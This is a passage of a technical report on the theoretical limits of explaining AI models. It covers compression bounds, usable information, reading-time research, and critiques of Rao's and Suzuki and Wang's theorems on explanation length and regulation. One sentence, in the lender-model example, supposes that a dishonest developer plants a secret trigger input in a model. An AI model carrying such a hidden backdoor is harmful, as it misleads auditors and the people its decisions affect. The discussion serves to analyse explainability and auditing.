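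The proofs don't transfer either. Perfect realism at most doubles the squared error because the decoder can add random detail without receiving more bits, but a reader can't make an unreadable text readable by adding random detail. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite Blau and Michaeli's tradeoff as an inspiration and leave a formal link to future work. They also add a requirement that, unlike the perception constraint, restricts the code. Under this requirement, which they call independent additivity, a person should be able to understand each feature in the explanation without knowing which others are active.

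### Three ways to formalise comprehensibility

The most direct analogue of realism is to require that explanations, taken together, have the same distribution as text that people write. This rightly constrains the explanations themselves, but its effect differs from that of realism in Blau and Michaeli's theorem, which usually requires extra information about the source. A text decompressor, a program that turns random-looking bits into text with nearly the same statistics as human writing, could turn the bits of any efficient code into a passable essay on gardening. A reader with the matching program can turn the essay back into bits and recover the model's state as accurately as before. Human-like text therefore needs no extra information about the source, but it needs more words because ordinary prose carries few bits per word.

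Nobody could learn anything about the model by reading that essay in the normal way, so human-like text is not sufficient for comprehensibility. It isn't necessary either, since people can understand a decision tree or a wiring diagram.

Another approach is to allow only explanations built from a fixed vocabulary of concepts that the reader already has. Gauderis and colleagues do this with a set of "human-interpretable terms". *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) supports the idea for small rules. Volunteers had 10 to 20 seconds to learn which amoebas in a set of drawings belonged to an invented species, and then classified every amoeba from memory. The amoebas differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. Across 41 types of rule, accuracy fell as the shortest formula for the rule in "and", "or" and "not"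 grew longer. Formula length and whether the species was the smaller or the larger group together explained about half of the variance in accuracy.

Shorter rules tend to be easier to understand when they are written in a vocabulary that suits the reader. Compactness and comprehensibility conflict when an explainer abandons that vocabulary to encode a rule in fewer bits.

The last approach is to limit what the reader can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt an intercepted message, so by Shannon's measure it carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does. To a real reader it carries almost none. They therefore represent the reader by a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. If T is the explanation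 and Y is what the reader wants to predict, they define:

H_V(Y|T) = the minimum of E[−log₂ f(Y|T)] over all prediction rules f in V

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

H_V(Y|T) is the reader's average surprisal when predicting Y from the explanation T with the best rule in V, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity without the explanation. The difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T), is called V-information or usable information. It is the number of bits by which the explanation improves the reader's predictions, so it can serve as a measure of simulatability. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

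Usable information has two properties that suit explanations. First, processing can increase it, whereas no processing can increase mutual information. Decrypting a message does this, and *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable without creating any. Second, usable information depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is believed to be hard, so the primes are far more useful for predicting the product than the product is for predicting the primes.

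Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the observer's running time instead. Among programs that finish within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises the sum of its length and the expected surprisal of the data under it. The program's length is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that this observer can extract, and the expected surprisal is what looks like noise to the observer. For example, if secure random number generators exist, one could expand a secret 128-bit key into a million bits. The output has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy, but to any efficient observer without the key it looks like nearly a million bits of noise with almost no structure. Gauderis and colleagues suggest epiplexity as a better measure for their theory, because standard description length assumes unlimited computing power and so models people poorly.

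Limits on computation explain why a compressed file is unreadable, whereas a fixed vocabulary excludes the file without explaining why. A limit on the number of bits alone would not explain this either. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) reviews models that treat a human decision-maker as a channel with a maximum number of bits. An encrypted text would be exactly as easy for such a channel to process as a plain one.

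Usable information is hard to measure for a person because nobody can list the prediction rules available to them. Xu and colleagues prove that it can be estimated reliably from samples if V, the family of allowed prediction rules, is simple enough, such as linear models. The estimate then measures how much information a linear model can use, and whether a person could use as much is a separate empirical question.

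### A bound on length and predictability

A simple inequality connects fidelity, length and how predictable the text is to its reader. The derivation is this report's own, though each step is standard. Let X be the state of the model, T the text, and q(T) the probability that the reader's expectations give to that text, including where it ends. If the reader can reconstruct X from T with an average error of at most D, then:

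R(D) ≤ I(X;T) ≤ H(T) ≤ E[−log₂ q(T)]

- The reader's reconstruction depends on the state only through the text, so it can't contain more information about the state than the text does. R(D) is the least information that any reconstruction with error D can contain.
- Mutual information is H(T) − H(T|X), which can't exceed H(T).
- The expected surprisal of a text is its entropy plus the relative entropy between the explainer's actual distribution of texts and the reader's expectations. Relative entropy is never negative.

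Expected surprisal is the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) times the average surprisal per token, so this product must be at least R(D). Suppose the required fidelity takes 1,000 bits. The explanation then needs at least 250 tokens if their surprisal to the reader averages 4 bits, and at least 500 if it averages 2 bits. An arbitrary code over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens carries up to 15.6 bits per token and needs only about 65 tokens, but a person couldn't understand it.

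Describing a model's real internal state in prose may take hundreds of tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues measure how many bits it takes to describe the activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. They calculate that the description takes about 1,405 bits for each token the model reads and captures 93% of the variance. If no shorter code could do as well, prose at 4 bits per token would need about 350 tokens to describe the model's state at a single token. But 1,405 bits is an upper limit for one kind of code, so the true minimum may be much lower.

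For a reader with unlimited computing power, the bound is nearly tight, because the text decompressor comes close to it on long blocks. Distortion, length and surprisal therefore trade off against one another, so at a fixed level of distortion, a more predictable text must be longer.

For ordinary explanations, the bound is usually loose. The choice between synonyms adds surprisal but no information about the model. Unfamiliar terms also add unnecessary surprisal. If an explainer uses a term once in 16 tokens but the reader expects it once in 1,024, each use has 10 bits of surprisal for the reader, whereas a code designed for the explainer's actual usage would use only 4 bits.

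### What surprisal measures and what it leaves out

The bound concerns comprehensibility only if surprising text is harder to understand. There is good evidence that such text is slower to read. Shain, Meister and colleagues (*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, 2024) analysed six English datasets with over 2.2 million measurements and found that the time spent on a word rises roughly in proportion to its surprisal. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (*Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, 2023) extended the evidence to eleven languages from five families.

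The exact shape of the relationship between surprisal and reading time is still in dispute. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) cites other work in which reading time rises faster than in proportion to surprisal. The choice of language model also matters. Researchers can't observe a reader's expectations, so they use a model's probabilities instead, and models that predict text more accurately don't always match human reading better. In Shain and colleagues' comparison, the small version of GPT-2 matched it better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters and predicts text more accurately. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) found that surprisal helps predict reading times in three collections of Mandarin data, but that the direction of the effect of model size differs between collections.

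The gap is larger for sentences that mislead the reader about their structure. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset", most people first take the girl to be feeding the lamb and have to reinterpret the sentence at "was". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites an experiment in which this ambiguity added more than 300 milliseconds of reading time over three words. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was only about 4 bits higher than in an unambiguous version. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, the rate estimated for GPT-2, surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

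Timkey and colleagues tested whether language models underestimate the delay because they can track more interpretations at once than people can. They used models that parse each sentence explicitly, and varied the number of parses the models kept from 1,000 down to one. Keeping fewer parses increased the predicted delay, but it remained far too small, even when the researchers removed every correct parse. The researchers suggest that reading also involves work that surprisal doesn't capture, such as reanalysing the sentence.

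The same estimate of 2 milliseconds per bit doesn't show which explanation people will understand best, because reading times record how long people look at words, not what they learn from them. If reading time rises in proportion to surprisal, 1,000 bits add about two seconds in total, whether the explainer spreads them over 250 tokens or 500. The longer text still takes more time, because every word takes some time even when it is fully predictable. The quickest explanation to read would then be the 65 tokens of arbitrary code, which no person could understand, but reading times for ordinary prose can't be extrapolated that far. Minimizing surprisal doesn't ensure a useful explanation either, since a text that repeats one familiar phrase is very easy to read but contains no information about the model.

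The bound therefore proves a tradeoff between fidelity, length and predictability. It is a tradeoff with comprehensibility only over the range where predictable wording helps the reader understand.

### A vote of nine features

The reader's vocabulary can matter more than the predictability of the wording. Suppose a model takes nine yes-or-no features as input and outputs "yes" when at least five are "yes". The explanation "at least five of nine" is exact, short and easy to understand for anyone who can count.

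Now suppose the reader knows only "and" and "or", and the explanation has to be a list of clauses, each of which is enough for a "yes". Each clause must name at least five features, because a shorter one would accept an input with only four "yes" features. An input with exactly five "yes" features can satisfy only the clause that names those five. The list therefore needs a clause for every set of five features, which makes 126 clauses and 630 conditions.

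Shorter lists have to be less faithful. The rules below show how agreement with the vote grows with length, assuming all 512 possible inputs are equally common. Only the exact rule is known to be the shortest for its level of agreement.

| Rule using only "and" and "or" | Conditions | Agreement with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| One feature is "yes" | 1 | 64% |
| Both features are "yes" in at least one of three separate pairs | 6 | 75% |
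| After splitting the features into a group of four and a group of five, three in the same group are "yes" | 42 | 84% |
| Five features are "yes", with every set of five listed | 630 | 100% |

For this reader, the three qualities conflict sharply. The last 16 percentage points of faithfulness require 588 more conditions. The exact rule is even longer than a bare table of the model's 512 outputs, since the table takes 512 bits and naming 630 features one after another takes about 2,000.

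The conflict worsens quickly with more features. An exact list for a majority vote of fifteen features needs 6,435 clauses and 51,480 conditions. A list that is allowed a fixed share of errors can be much shorter. *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* (2009) proves that its length needs to grow only exponentially in the square root of the number of features, whereas the length of an exact list grows exponentially in the number of features itself.

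Allowing clauses inside clauses also shortens the rules. One can split nine features into groups of four and five and go through the ways that five "yes" votes can fall between the groups. Applying the same trick within each group gives an exact rule with 73 conditions. For large votes, the number of conditions in a construction by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant grows only as about n^5.3, where n is the number of features. These nested rules are much shorter than the lists, but a person would probably struggle to see that they describe a simple vote.

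Measuring usable information, which depends on what the reader can compute, leads to the same conclusion. A reader who can look at only one of the nine features gains about 0.055 bits about the output, out of a possible 1 bit. If the explainer adds a tenth feature, "five or more of the others are 'yes'", the same reader can look at that one and gain the full bit. The tenth feature is computed entirely from the other nine, so the reader gains more only because the explainer has done the counting.

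Experiments can partly settle which operations count as simple. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, give the example of the rule "red or square, but not both". Written with only "and", "or" and "not", this rule is longer than "red or square". If the reader's mind had "one or the other but not both" as a basic operation, the two rules would be equally simple. The researchers taught people over 100 rules and compared how well different sets of basic operations accounted for the pattern of learning. The best fit was a rich set of overlapping operations rather than a minimal set, and it included some operations that refer to objects in general ("there is another object of the same shape"). People therefore bring more operations to an explanation than the and-or reader does, but still a limited set.

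An explainer can also teach the missing concept. If the language allows definitions, the explainer can define "at least k of n" once and then reuse it. For the same reason, switching between general programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The and-or language doesn't allow definitions, so the extra length it needs grows without limit as the vote gets larger. For a single explanation, even a constant can matter a lot, because defining the terms may take longer than stating the rule.

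### What the reader already knows

Information theory calls such prior knowledge side information, meaning something the decoder has before the message arrives. If the explainer and the reader share knowledge K, the surprisal bound still holds with every term conditional on K:

R(D|K) ≤ I(X;T|K) ≤ H(T|K) ≤ E[−log₂ q(T|K)]

An explanation can be much shorter if it relies on what the reader already knows. Specifying an arbitrary rule on nine yes-or-no features takes 512 bits, one for each possible input. If the reader already knows that the rule has the form "at least k of these features", there are at most 4,608 possibilities, and about 12 bits are enough to pick one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes conditional usable information as what a variable adds, for a given family of predictors, beyond another variable they already have.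 By this measure, an explanation that only repeats what the reader knows adds no usable information, even if it is true and clear.

Explainers rarely know exactly what a reader knows. *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (2014) separates two cases. If the sender and receiver share the same wrong expectations, messages get longer, but the receiver still decodes them correctly. If their expectations differ, the receiver may misunderstand. *Compression Without a Common Prior* (Juba, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) studied codes for expectations that differ by a bounded amount. It found that the resulting scheme resembles natural language much more than ordinary digital codes do, and argued that compression requires some ambiguity. *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) analysed how much longer messages have to be because of this uncertainty, both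 when the receiver must always recover the message and when occasional failures are acceptable.

An explanation for a mixed audience may therefore have to be longer than an equally faithful one for a known reader. A statistician can understand "a majority vote of nine features" immediately, while another reader may need the idea explained.

Whether faithfulness, compactness and comprehensibility conflict for a given model thus depends on the reader. One sentence about the nine-feature model can achieve all three for a reader who can count, but no list can for a reader limited to "and" and "or". But prior knowledge can't remove the conflict for every model, because there are 2^512 possible rules on nine yes-or-no features and far fewer short sentences in any language.

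## Must a fully faithful explanation be long?

A counting argument shows that some models have no short exact explanation, but it doesn't identify them. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argued more broadly that advanced AI systems would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately. Two later papers prove general theorems showing that exact explanations must sometimes be long. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, considers exact and approximate explanations of any model, while Suzuki and Wang consider exact explanations of models that assign probabilities to their outputs, as language models do. Neither paper shows that a nearly exact explanation of a real model must be long.

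### Exact explanations and the complexity gap

Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates it. An explanation counts as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes it, is at most k bits. Two functions then describe the best that any explanation can do:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any explanation of at most k bits

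κ_f(δ) = the fewest bits in any explanation with error at most δ

The smallest error possible within a length limit k and the shortest length possible within an error limit describe the same curve, as the distortion-rate and rate-distortion functions do in compression. Raising k can't increase the smallest error, because every shorter explanation is still allowed.

At zero error, κ_f(0) = K(f), so an exact explanation needs as many bits as the model's own shortest program. Rao's "complexity gap theorem" makes the same point by showing that an explanation g must disagree with the model f on at least one input if K(g) is below K(f) by more than a constant. If g matched f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not exceed K(g). This proof follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity and uses no facts about AI or people.

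K(f) can also be much smaller than the file that stores the model. A network with a billion weights may compute a simple rule that has a short exact explanation. Since no algorithm can compute K(f) in general, we usually can't use the theorem to determine how long an exact explanation of a particular network has to be.

The disagreement the theorem guarantees may be tiny. Suppose a lender's model uses 1,000 yes-or-no features and approves an applicant whenever the first feature is "yes", but does the opposite for one arbitrary combination of all 1,000. Stating that combination takes about 1,000 bits, so K(f) is about 1,000. The explanation "it approves when the first feature is yes" is far shorter and is wrong for only one of the 2^1000 possible inputs.

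Whether the short explanation is good depends on how we measure error. Rao uses both the average error over the inputs that occur and the worst error on any input. The short explanation's average error is practically zero, but its worst-case error is as bad as that of an explanation that is always wrong. Worst-case error is sometimes the right measure, because if a dishonest developer planted the exception as a secret trigger, that single input might matter more than all the others.

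Rao also claims, incorrectly, that κ_f(0) = K(f) holds for average error when some inputs never occur. If the exceptional combination never occurs, the short explanation has an average error of exactly zero. The proof adds the missing outputs to the explanation without counting the bits needed to state them.

### How wrong must a short explanation be?

A more informative theorem concerns models with random outputs. Suppose a fair coin flip sets the model's output for each combination of n yes-or-no features, and those outputs then stay fixed. The full table of outputs has 2^n bits, and almost certainly no description of it is much shorter. Rao states that, with high probability, every explanation even slightly shorter than the table is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs.

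That overstates the result. The proof adds up, over all short explanations, the chance that each one does well. The sum is small only for explanations of up to about 18% of the table's length. Above roughly 19%, the claim is false, because the table is a series of fair coin flips and Shannon's rate-distortion function gives the length needed for each error rate. For 20 features, the table has 1,048,576 bits, and the approximate lengths are:

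| Share of outputs wrong | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,049,000 |
| 1% | 964,000 |
| 10% | 557,000 |
| 25% | 198,000 |
| 40% | 30,000 |
| 50% | almost none |

The corrected result still shows a tradeoff between length and average faithfulness, since no short explanation of a random table is right much more than half the time. This rules out the kind of short, mostly accurate explanation that was possible for the lender's model.

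Trained models aren't random tables, however. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits. A random table on 50 features would take about 70,000 times as many, so the network can't be computing one. Its outputs must have a lot of structure, though a short explanation may not be able to capture it.

Rao also offers a theorem of diminishing returns, under which each extra bit beyond some length reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. This is trivially true because an explanation as long as the model's shortest program can already have zero error, so further bits can't reduce it. The theorem doesn't establish diminishing returns for shorter explanations, which are the ones people want.

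### More inputs and smaller neighbourhoods

Many models give a score that changes gradually with the input. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. Rao argues that the length of such a function's explanation grows exponentially with the number of input variables, d.

An explanation can match a model to within an error δ by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and listing one output value for each. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, δ is 0.1, and L, the maximum rate at which the output changes with the inputs, is 1. Two inputs then need 64 cubes, and ten need about 1.1 trillion. In general, for d inputs, the explanation's length is at most on the order of (L/δ)^d log(L/δ) bits.

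This is only an upper bound, and some Lipschitz functions have much shorter explanations. For example, the average of ten inputs is a Lipschitz function, and the phrase "the average of the ten inputs" explains it exactly. Rao also gives a lower bound, but solving it for length gives growth proportional to d, not exponential growth. The lower bound also can't hold for every Lipschitz function, since a constant function has a very short exact explanation.

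A standard counting argument proves that, for some functions, the length of the explanation must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing the range of each of ten inputs into four equal parts gives 4^10 cubes. A function with L = 1 can have either a peak 0.125 high or a dip 0.125 deep in the middle of each cube. No explanation that stays within 0.1 of the true output can fit both a peak and a dip in the same cube, so each pattern of peaks and dips needs its own explanation. There are 2^(4^10) patterns, so at least one of them needs an explanation of over a million bits. With 20 inputs, the figure is over a trillion.

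Real data may avoid this growth. Rao shows that if the inputs that occur lie on a surface of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d in the upper bound. For data with 1,000 measurements that vary in only ten ways, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. The bound then guarantees a much shorter explanation, though it may still be very long.

An explanation can also be shorter if it covers the model only near one input. The best local explanation can't have a larger worst-case error than the best global one of the same length, because the global one can also be used locally. Rao goes further and claims that a local explanation needs only about log(Lr/δ) bits for a neighbourhood of radius r. The proof works when r is at most δ/L. Within that radius the output barely changes, so one number is enough. For example, "all applicants this similar to you score about 0.7" is accurate and short, but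 it gives no reason for the score.

For larger neighbourhoods, the proof relies on a program that finds which small region an input is in and returns "the appropriate constant", but the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store those constants. The peaks and dips also fit inside a larger neighbourhood, where some functions again need explanations whose length grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

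### Coding an output with the model's own probabilities

Suzuki and Wang relate the length of an explanation to how well the model performs and how hard its task is. Given an input x, a language model assigns a probability Q(y|x) to each possible output y. Its log-loss is −log₂ Q(y|x), where y is the correct output. Suzuki and Wang measure the difficulty of the task by C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x.

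An explanation is completely faithful, in their sense, if a fixed program called the interpreter can use it to compute every one of the model's probabilities to any precision. For an explanation of s bits, they prove:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + s + 2 log₂(s + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The constant c is the same for all models, inputs and outputs. The proof builds a program that prints y:

1. The interpreter reads the explanation and computes the model's probabilities.
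2. Those probabilities provide a code. Lay all the possible outputs along a line of length 1, each taking up a stretch as long as its probability, and name an output by the binary digits of a point in its stretch. An output with probability 1/8 needs about three digits. In general the code needs about −log₂ Q(y|x) digits, plus at most four.
3. A single program can therefore consist of a decoder, the interpreter, the explanation and the digits for y. The term 2 log₂(s + 1) covers the cost of marking where the explanation ends.
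4. This program prints y when given x, so it can't be shorter than C(y|x). Moving the fixed lengths of the decoder and the interpreter to the other side gives c, which is negative.

Suppose the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits, the model's log-loss on it is 2,000 bits, and c is zero. Then s + 2 log₂(s + 1) must be at least 8,000, so the explanation needs about 7,974 bits, or about 1,140 characters at seven bits per character.

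Suzuki and Wang call the result a "quadrilemma" because a complex task, good performance, complete faithfulness and a short explanation can't all occur together. In a talk, they showed how dropping one condition makes the other three easy to meet. A chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI" has a short, exact explanation but performs badly. A program that repeats the user's words does its task perfectly, but the task is trivial. A good chatbot's code and weights explain it exactly, but nobody can read them.

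Some kinds of complexity don't require a long explanation. If the task is to produce 10,000 fair coin flips, the output almost always has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, but the best possible log-loss is also 10,000 bits. The two cancel, so "it flips a fair coin 10,000 times" is both short and exact. But if the task is to print a particular irregular string of 10,000 bits, a good model has a log-loss near zero, and an exact explanation has to contain the string.

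Suzuki and Wang similarly prove that a task's true probabilities can be arbitrarily complex even when a model with a short exact explanation performs the task almost perfectly, because the complexity may lie in a tiny change to the probabilities of two rare outputs. So a model's explanation doesn't have to be long just because the model works in a complex world.

### One answer or a million

The bound in the example is too small to show that the explanation is uninterpretable. At 238 words per minute, the reading speed Suzuki and Wang cite, 1,140 characters take about a minute to read. Seven bits per character is much denser than normal prose, so by the surprisal bound a readable version would be several times longer, but it would still fit on a few pages.

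The theorem can't require an explanation of a single output to be much longer than the output itself, because a program can always print the output by containing a copy of it. The 10,000-bit answer could fit in about 1,430 characters. Suzuki and Wang support their claim about human limits with much larger numbers. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. Someone reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits in a year, whereas a model with 7 billion eight-bit weights has 56 billion. These numbers show that people can't read all the weights, but not that every exact explanation is that long.

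Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the longest explanation needed for any one input, up to a constant. Applying their proof to many questions at once gives a stronger result. Suppose a model correctly gives the birth dates of a million people born over one century, with near certainty. Each date carries about 15 bits, so an explanation of any single answer can be very short. But one explanation of all the answers must supply about 15 million bits, or over 2 million characters, unless the interpreter already contains the dates.

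The best argument that exact explanations of large language models must be long is probably that these models store a huge number of facts that don't follow from any short rule. An exact explanation has to reproduce all of them, along with the model's mistakes. But a long explanation may still be usable. Anyone could look up a name in a directory of a million birth dates and predict the model's answer, even though nobody could memorise the whole directory. The shortness that Suzuki and Wang require matters more for understanding a whole model at once than for checking one output.

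### What the interpreter already contains

The example set c to zero, which amounts to assuming an interpreter of zero length. In the paper, c includes a term that subtracts three times the interpreter program's length. The factor of three comes from a loose step in the proof, and a tighter proof would subtract the length only about once. Either way, a longer interpreter weakens the bound.

Suzuki and Wang allow any computable interpreter, and in their talk they mention a language model as an example of a computable function. A small language model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, so with that as the interpreter, the inequality sets no minimum length for the explanation of a 10,000-bit answer. If the interpreter already contains a copy of the model, the explanation can be just the model's name. For the birth dates, a reader with the right reference book would need only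 its title.

This doesn't make the theorem trivial, because the interpreter has to stay fixed while the models vary. If a model stores far more information than its reader already has, an exact explanation of it must still be long. But nobody knows how long a program representing a human reader would be, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many pages a human would need.

### What follows for approximate explanations

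Suzuki and Wang define faithfulness very strictly. The explanation must determine every probability to any precision, even for outputs that will never appear. They leave weaker definitions to future work, but their inequality still limits some approximate explanations, because it applies to any probabilities an interpreter can compute from a text, whether or not they match the model's.

For the same 10,000-bit output, with c again at zero, predictions made from a 1,000-bit explanation have a log-loss of at least 8,980 bits, compared with the model's 2,000. They therefore give the correct output a far lower probability than the model does. In this setting, each bit removed from the explanation raises the minimum log-loss by about one bit.

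This tradeoff between length and accuracy applies to predicting an entire output word for word. An explanation that predicts only whether a chatbot will refuse a request, or whether a model will approve a loan, can be much shorter because it predicts much less.

None of these results shows that making an explanation comprehensible requires extra length, because Rao uses shortness as a stand-in for comprehensibility, and Suzuki and Wang use it as a necessary condition. The lower limits they prove on length apply to readable explanations too, since those are also descriptions. But when Rao proves that a short explanation exists, that explanation may be impossible for anyone to follow. The and-or reader from the previous section needed 630 conditions for a vote of nine features that a very short program can compute.

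### What can regulators conclude?

Rao draws a broad political conclusion from the complexity gap. According to the "regulatory impossibility theorem", no set of rules can allow unlimited AI capabilities while ensuring that explanations are interpretable to people and have negligible error. Regulators would have to limit capabilities, tolerate errors or give up on human-readable explanations.

The proof assumes that models with unrestricted capabilities can be arbitrarily complex, so some will exceed any length a person can handle. A shorter explanation of such a model then has an error above zero. Rao adds that the error stops being negligible as the gap widens, but this doesn't follow. The minimum error in Rao's earlier theorem is the smallest distance between two different outputs, which doesn't depend on the model's complexity. This minimum is also for the worst-case error, and it is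 zero for a score that can take any value, because two such scores can be arbitrarily close.

Another theorem in the paper does state that error rises with the model's complexity, but its proof first assumes that the smallest distance between outputs shrinks as models become more complex, and then treats that distance as growing. The lender's model is a counterexample for average error. If it used a million features instead of 1,000, stating its one exception would take about a million bits, but the same short explanation would have an even lower average error.

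A program can be capable without being complex. Given enough time, a short program could play chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation. By Rao's definition, this program is highly interpretable, but no person could use it to predict a move. Kolmogorov complexity has this weakness because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

Two weaker versions of the impossibility claim are correct. If the outputs are yes or no and the rules allow no mistake on any possible input, then a sufficiently complex model can't have a short enough explanation. And the random tables show that, for any length limit, some possible model has no explanation within the limit that is even roughly accurate. A regulator therefore can't promise a short and accurate explanation of every possible model. These theorems don't establish whether the models that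 companies deploy are among the hard cases.

Existing rules mostly don't require explanations to be exact. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It sets no maximum length for an explanation and doesn't require it to match the model on every input, although Rao suggests that the Article's requirements may be contradictory. In guidance on medical devices, American, Canadian and British regulators ask manufacturers to explain how a model reaches its outputs "when this information is available and easily understood". Rao's other examples, including banking rules on model risk, would conflict with the theorems only if regulators read them as requiring near-perfect explanations within a fixed length.

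Rao's practical advice is better than the impossibility theorem. Rao recommends that rules state how much error is acceptable, for which inputs and for what purpose, and that they be stricter where the risks are higher. An auditor may need a different explanation from a person refused a loan. This advice would be sensible even if short exact explanations were common.

Neither paper seems to have drawn a published rebuttal. The most detailed response to Rao is *The Explainability Trilemma* (2026), a post in a newsletter on AI assurance. It accepts the theorem but points out that the model and its explanation may disagree only on inputs that never occur in use. For example, a model that reads retinal scans might differ from its explanation only for combinations of measurements that no eye could produce. But a new group of patients, a new sensor or a deliberate attack could introduce inputs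 on which the explanation fails. The post therefore recommends that developers record which inputs an explanation covers and monitor whether the system still receives such inputs.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites Rao and makes the stronger claim that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that no human-readable rules can capture. Cheng argues that a complete set of rules would amount to an expert system, a program built from hand-written if-then rules, and that expert systems have proved much weaker than language models. But people's failure to write good enough rules does not show that no such rules exist. Rao's theorem doesn't show this either, because it only limits how short the rules can be.

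Some legal arguments against mandatory explanations don't depend on these proofs. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that the law should require explainability only if it meets certain conditions, which current methods often fail to meet and perhaps can't.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. This is a reasonable working assumption for large language models, although it rests partly on the hypothesis that no short program could do what these models do, which they say nobody can confirm by calculation. The assumption is too strong for AI in general. Some of the random forests that Vidal and colleagues studied can be reproduced exactly by a single decision tree with only 12 leaves, and a regulator could reasonably ask for a completely faithful explanation of those.

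## When does a short, faithful explanation of a single decision exist?

People usually ask about one decision at a time, and explaining one decision can be much shorter than describing the whole model exactly. Writing out the vote of nine yes-or-no features with "and" and "or" took 630 conditions. But if the model outputs "yes" for a particular applicant, naming any five of that applicant's "yes" features explains the output completely, because the other four features can't change it.

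Computer scientists call a set of an input's features a sufficient reason for a model's output if every other input with the same values for those features gets the same output. Barceló, Monet and colleagues, in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the example of a journal that rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contains. Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, the whole input, but may not have a small one.

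A looser version allows some error. The named features then only have to fix the output with high probability when the other features vary at random. For the nine-feature vote, with all inputs equally common, the error falls as the explanation gets longer:

| "Yes" features named | Chance that a matching input gets a different output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 3% |
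| 5 | 0% |

No other choice of features is more faithful at any of these lengths, so compactness and faithfulness trade off for this decision. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) connects this tradeoff to compression by showing that finding the smallest set of relevant features is essentially the same task as computing a rate-distortion function.

An explanation that is allowed to be wrong 1% of the time can be much shorter than an exact one. Suppose a lender's model asks eleven yes-or-no questions. It rejects everyone without a steady income and approves everyone with one, unless exactly one of the other ten answers is "no". An applicant who answers "yes" to all eleven is approved, but changing any one answer would lead to a rejection, so an exact sufficient reason has to name all eleven features. "Steady income" alone predicts approval correctly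 for all but 10 of the 1,024 combinations of the other answers, an error rate of less than 1%.

Adding features to this explanation increases its error at first. If it includes steady income and one other "yes", the error rises from 1.0% to 1.8%. If it includes steady income and nine others, the error is 50%, because the decision then depends on the one remaining answer. An explainer that adds features one at a time would therefore produce no improvement until it had added them all.

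In a loan example from Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), an exact reason for approval names six conditions, including citizenship and length of employment. A shorter reason that names only income and debt ratio has an error of 2%. Koriche and colleagues prefer the shorter one because, according to the psychological research they cite, people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once. Researchers in this area use an explanation's size as a proxy for its comprehensibility.

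### Finding a short reason

A short reason may exist even if no one can find it. A model with d features has 2^d possible sets of features, and checking one set may mean running the model on an enormous number of inputs. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard several such tasks are for three kinds of model. In the table, "easy" means the time needed grows only polynomially with the model's size.

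| Task | Decision trees | Weighted votes | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is an exact sufficient reason | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest exact sufficient reason | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the fewest changes that would flip the output | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Count the matching inputs that get a "yes" | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

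No efficient method exists for any of the other entries unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably even harder, because even checking a proposed answer is hard.

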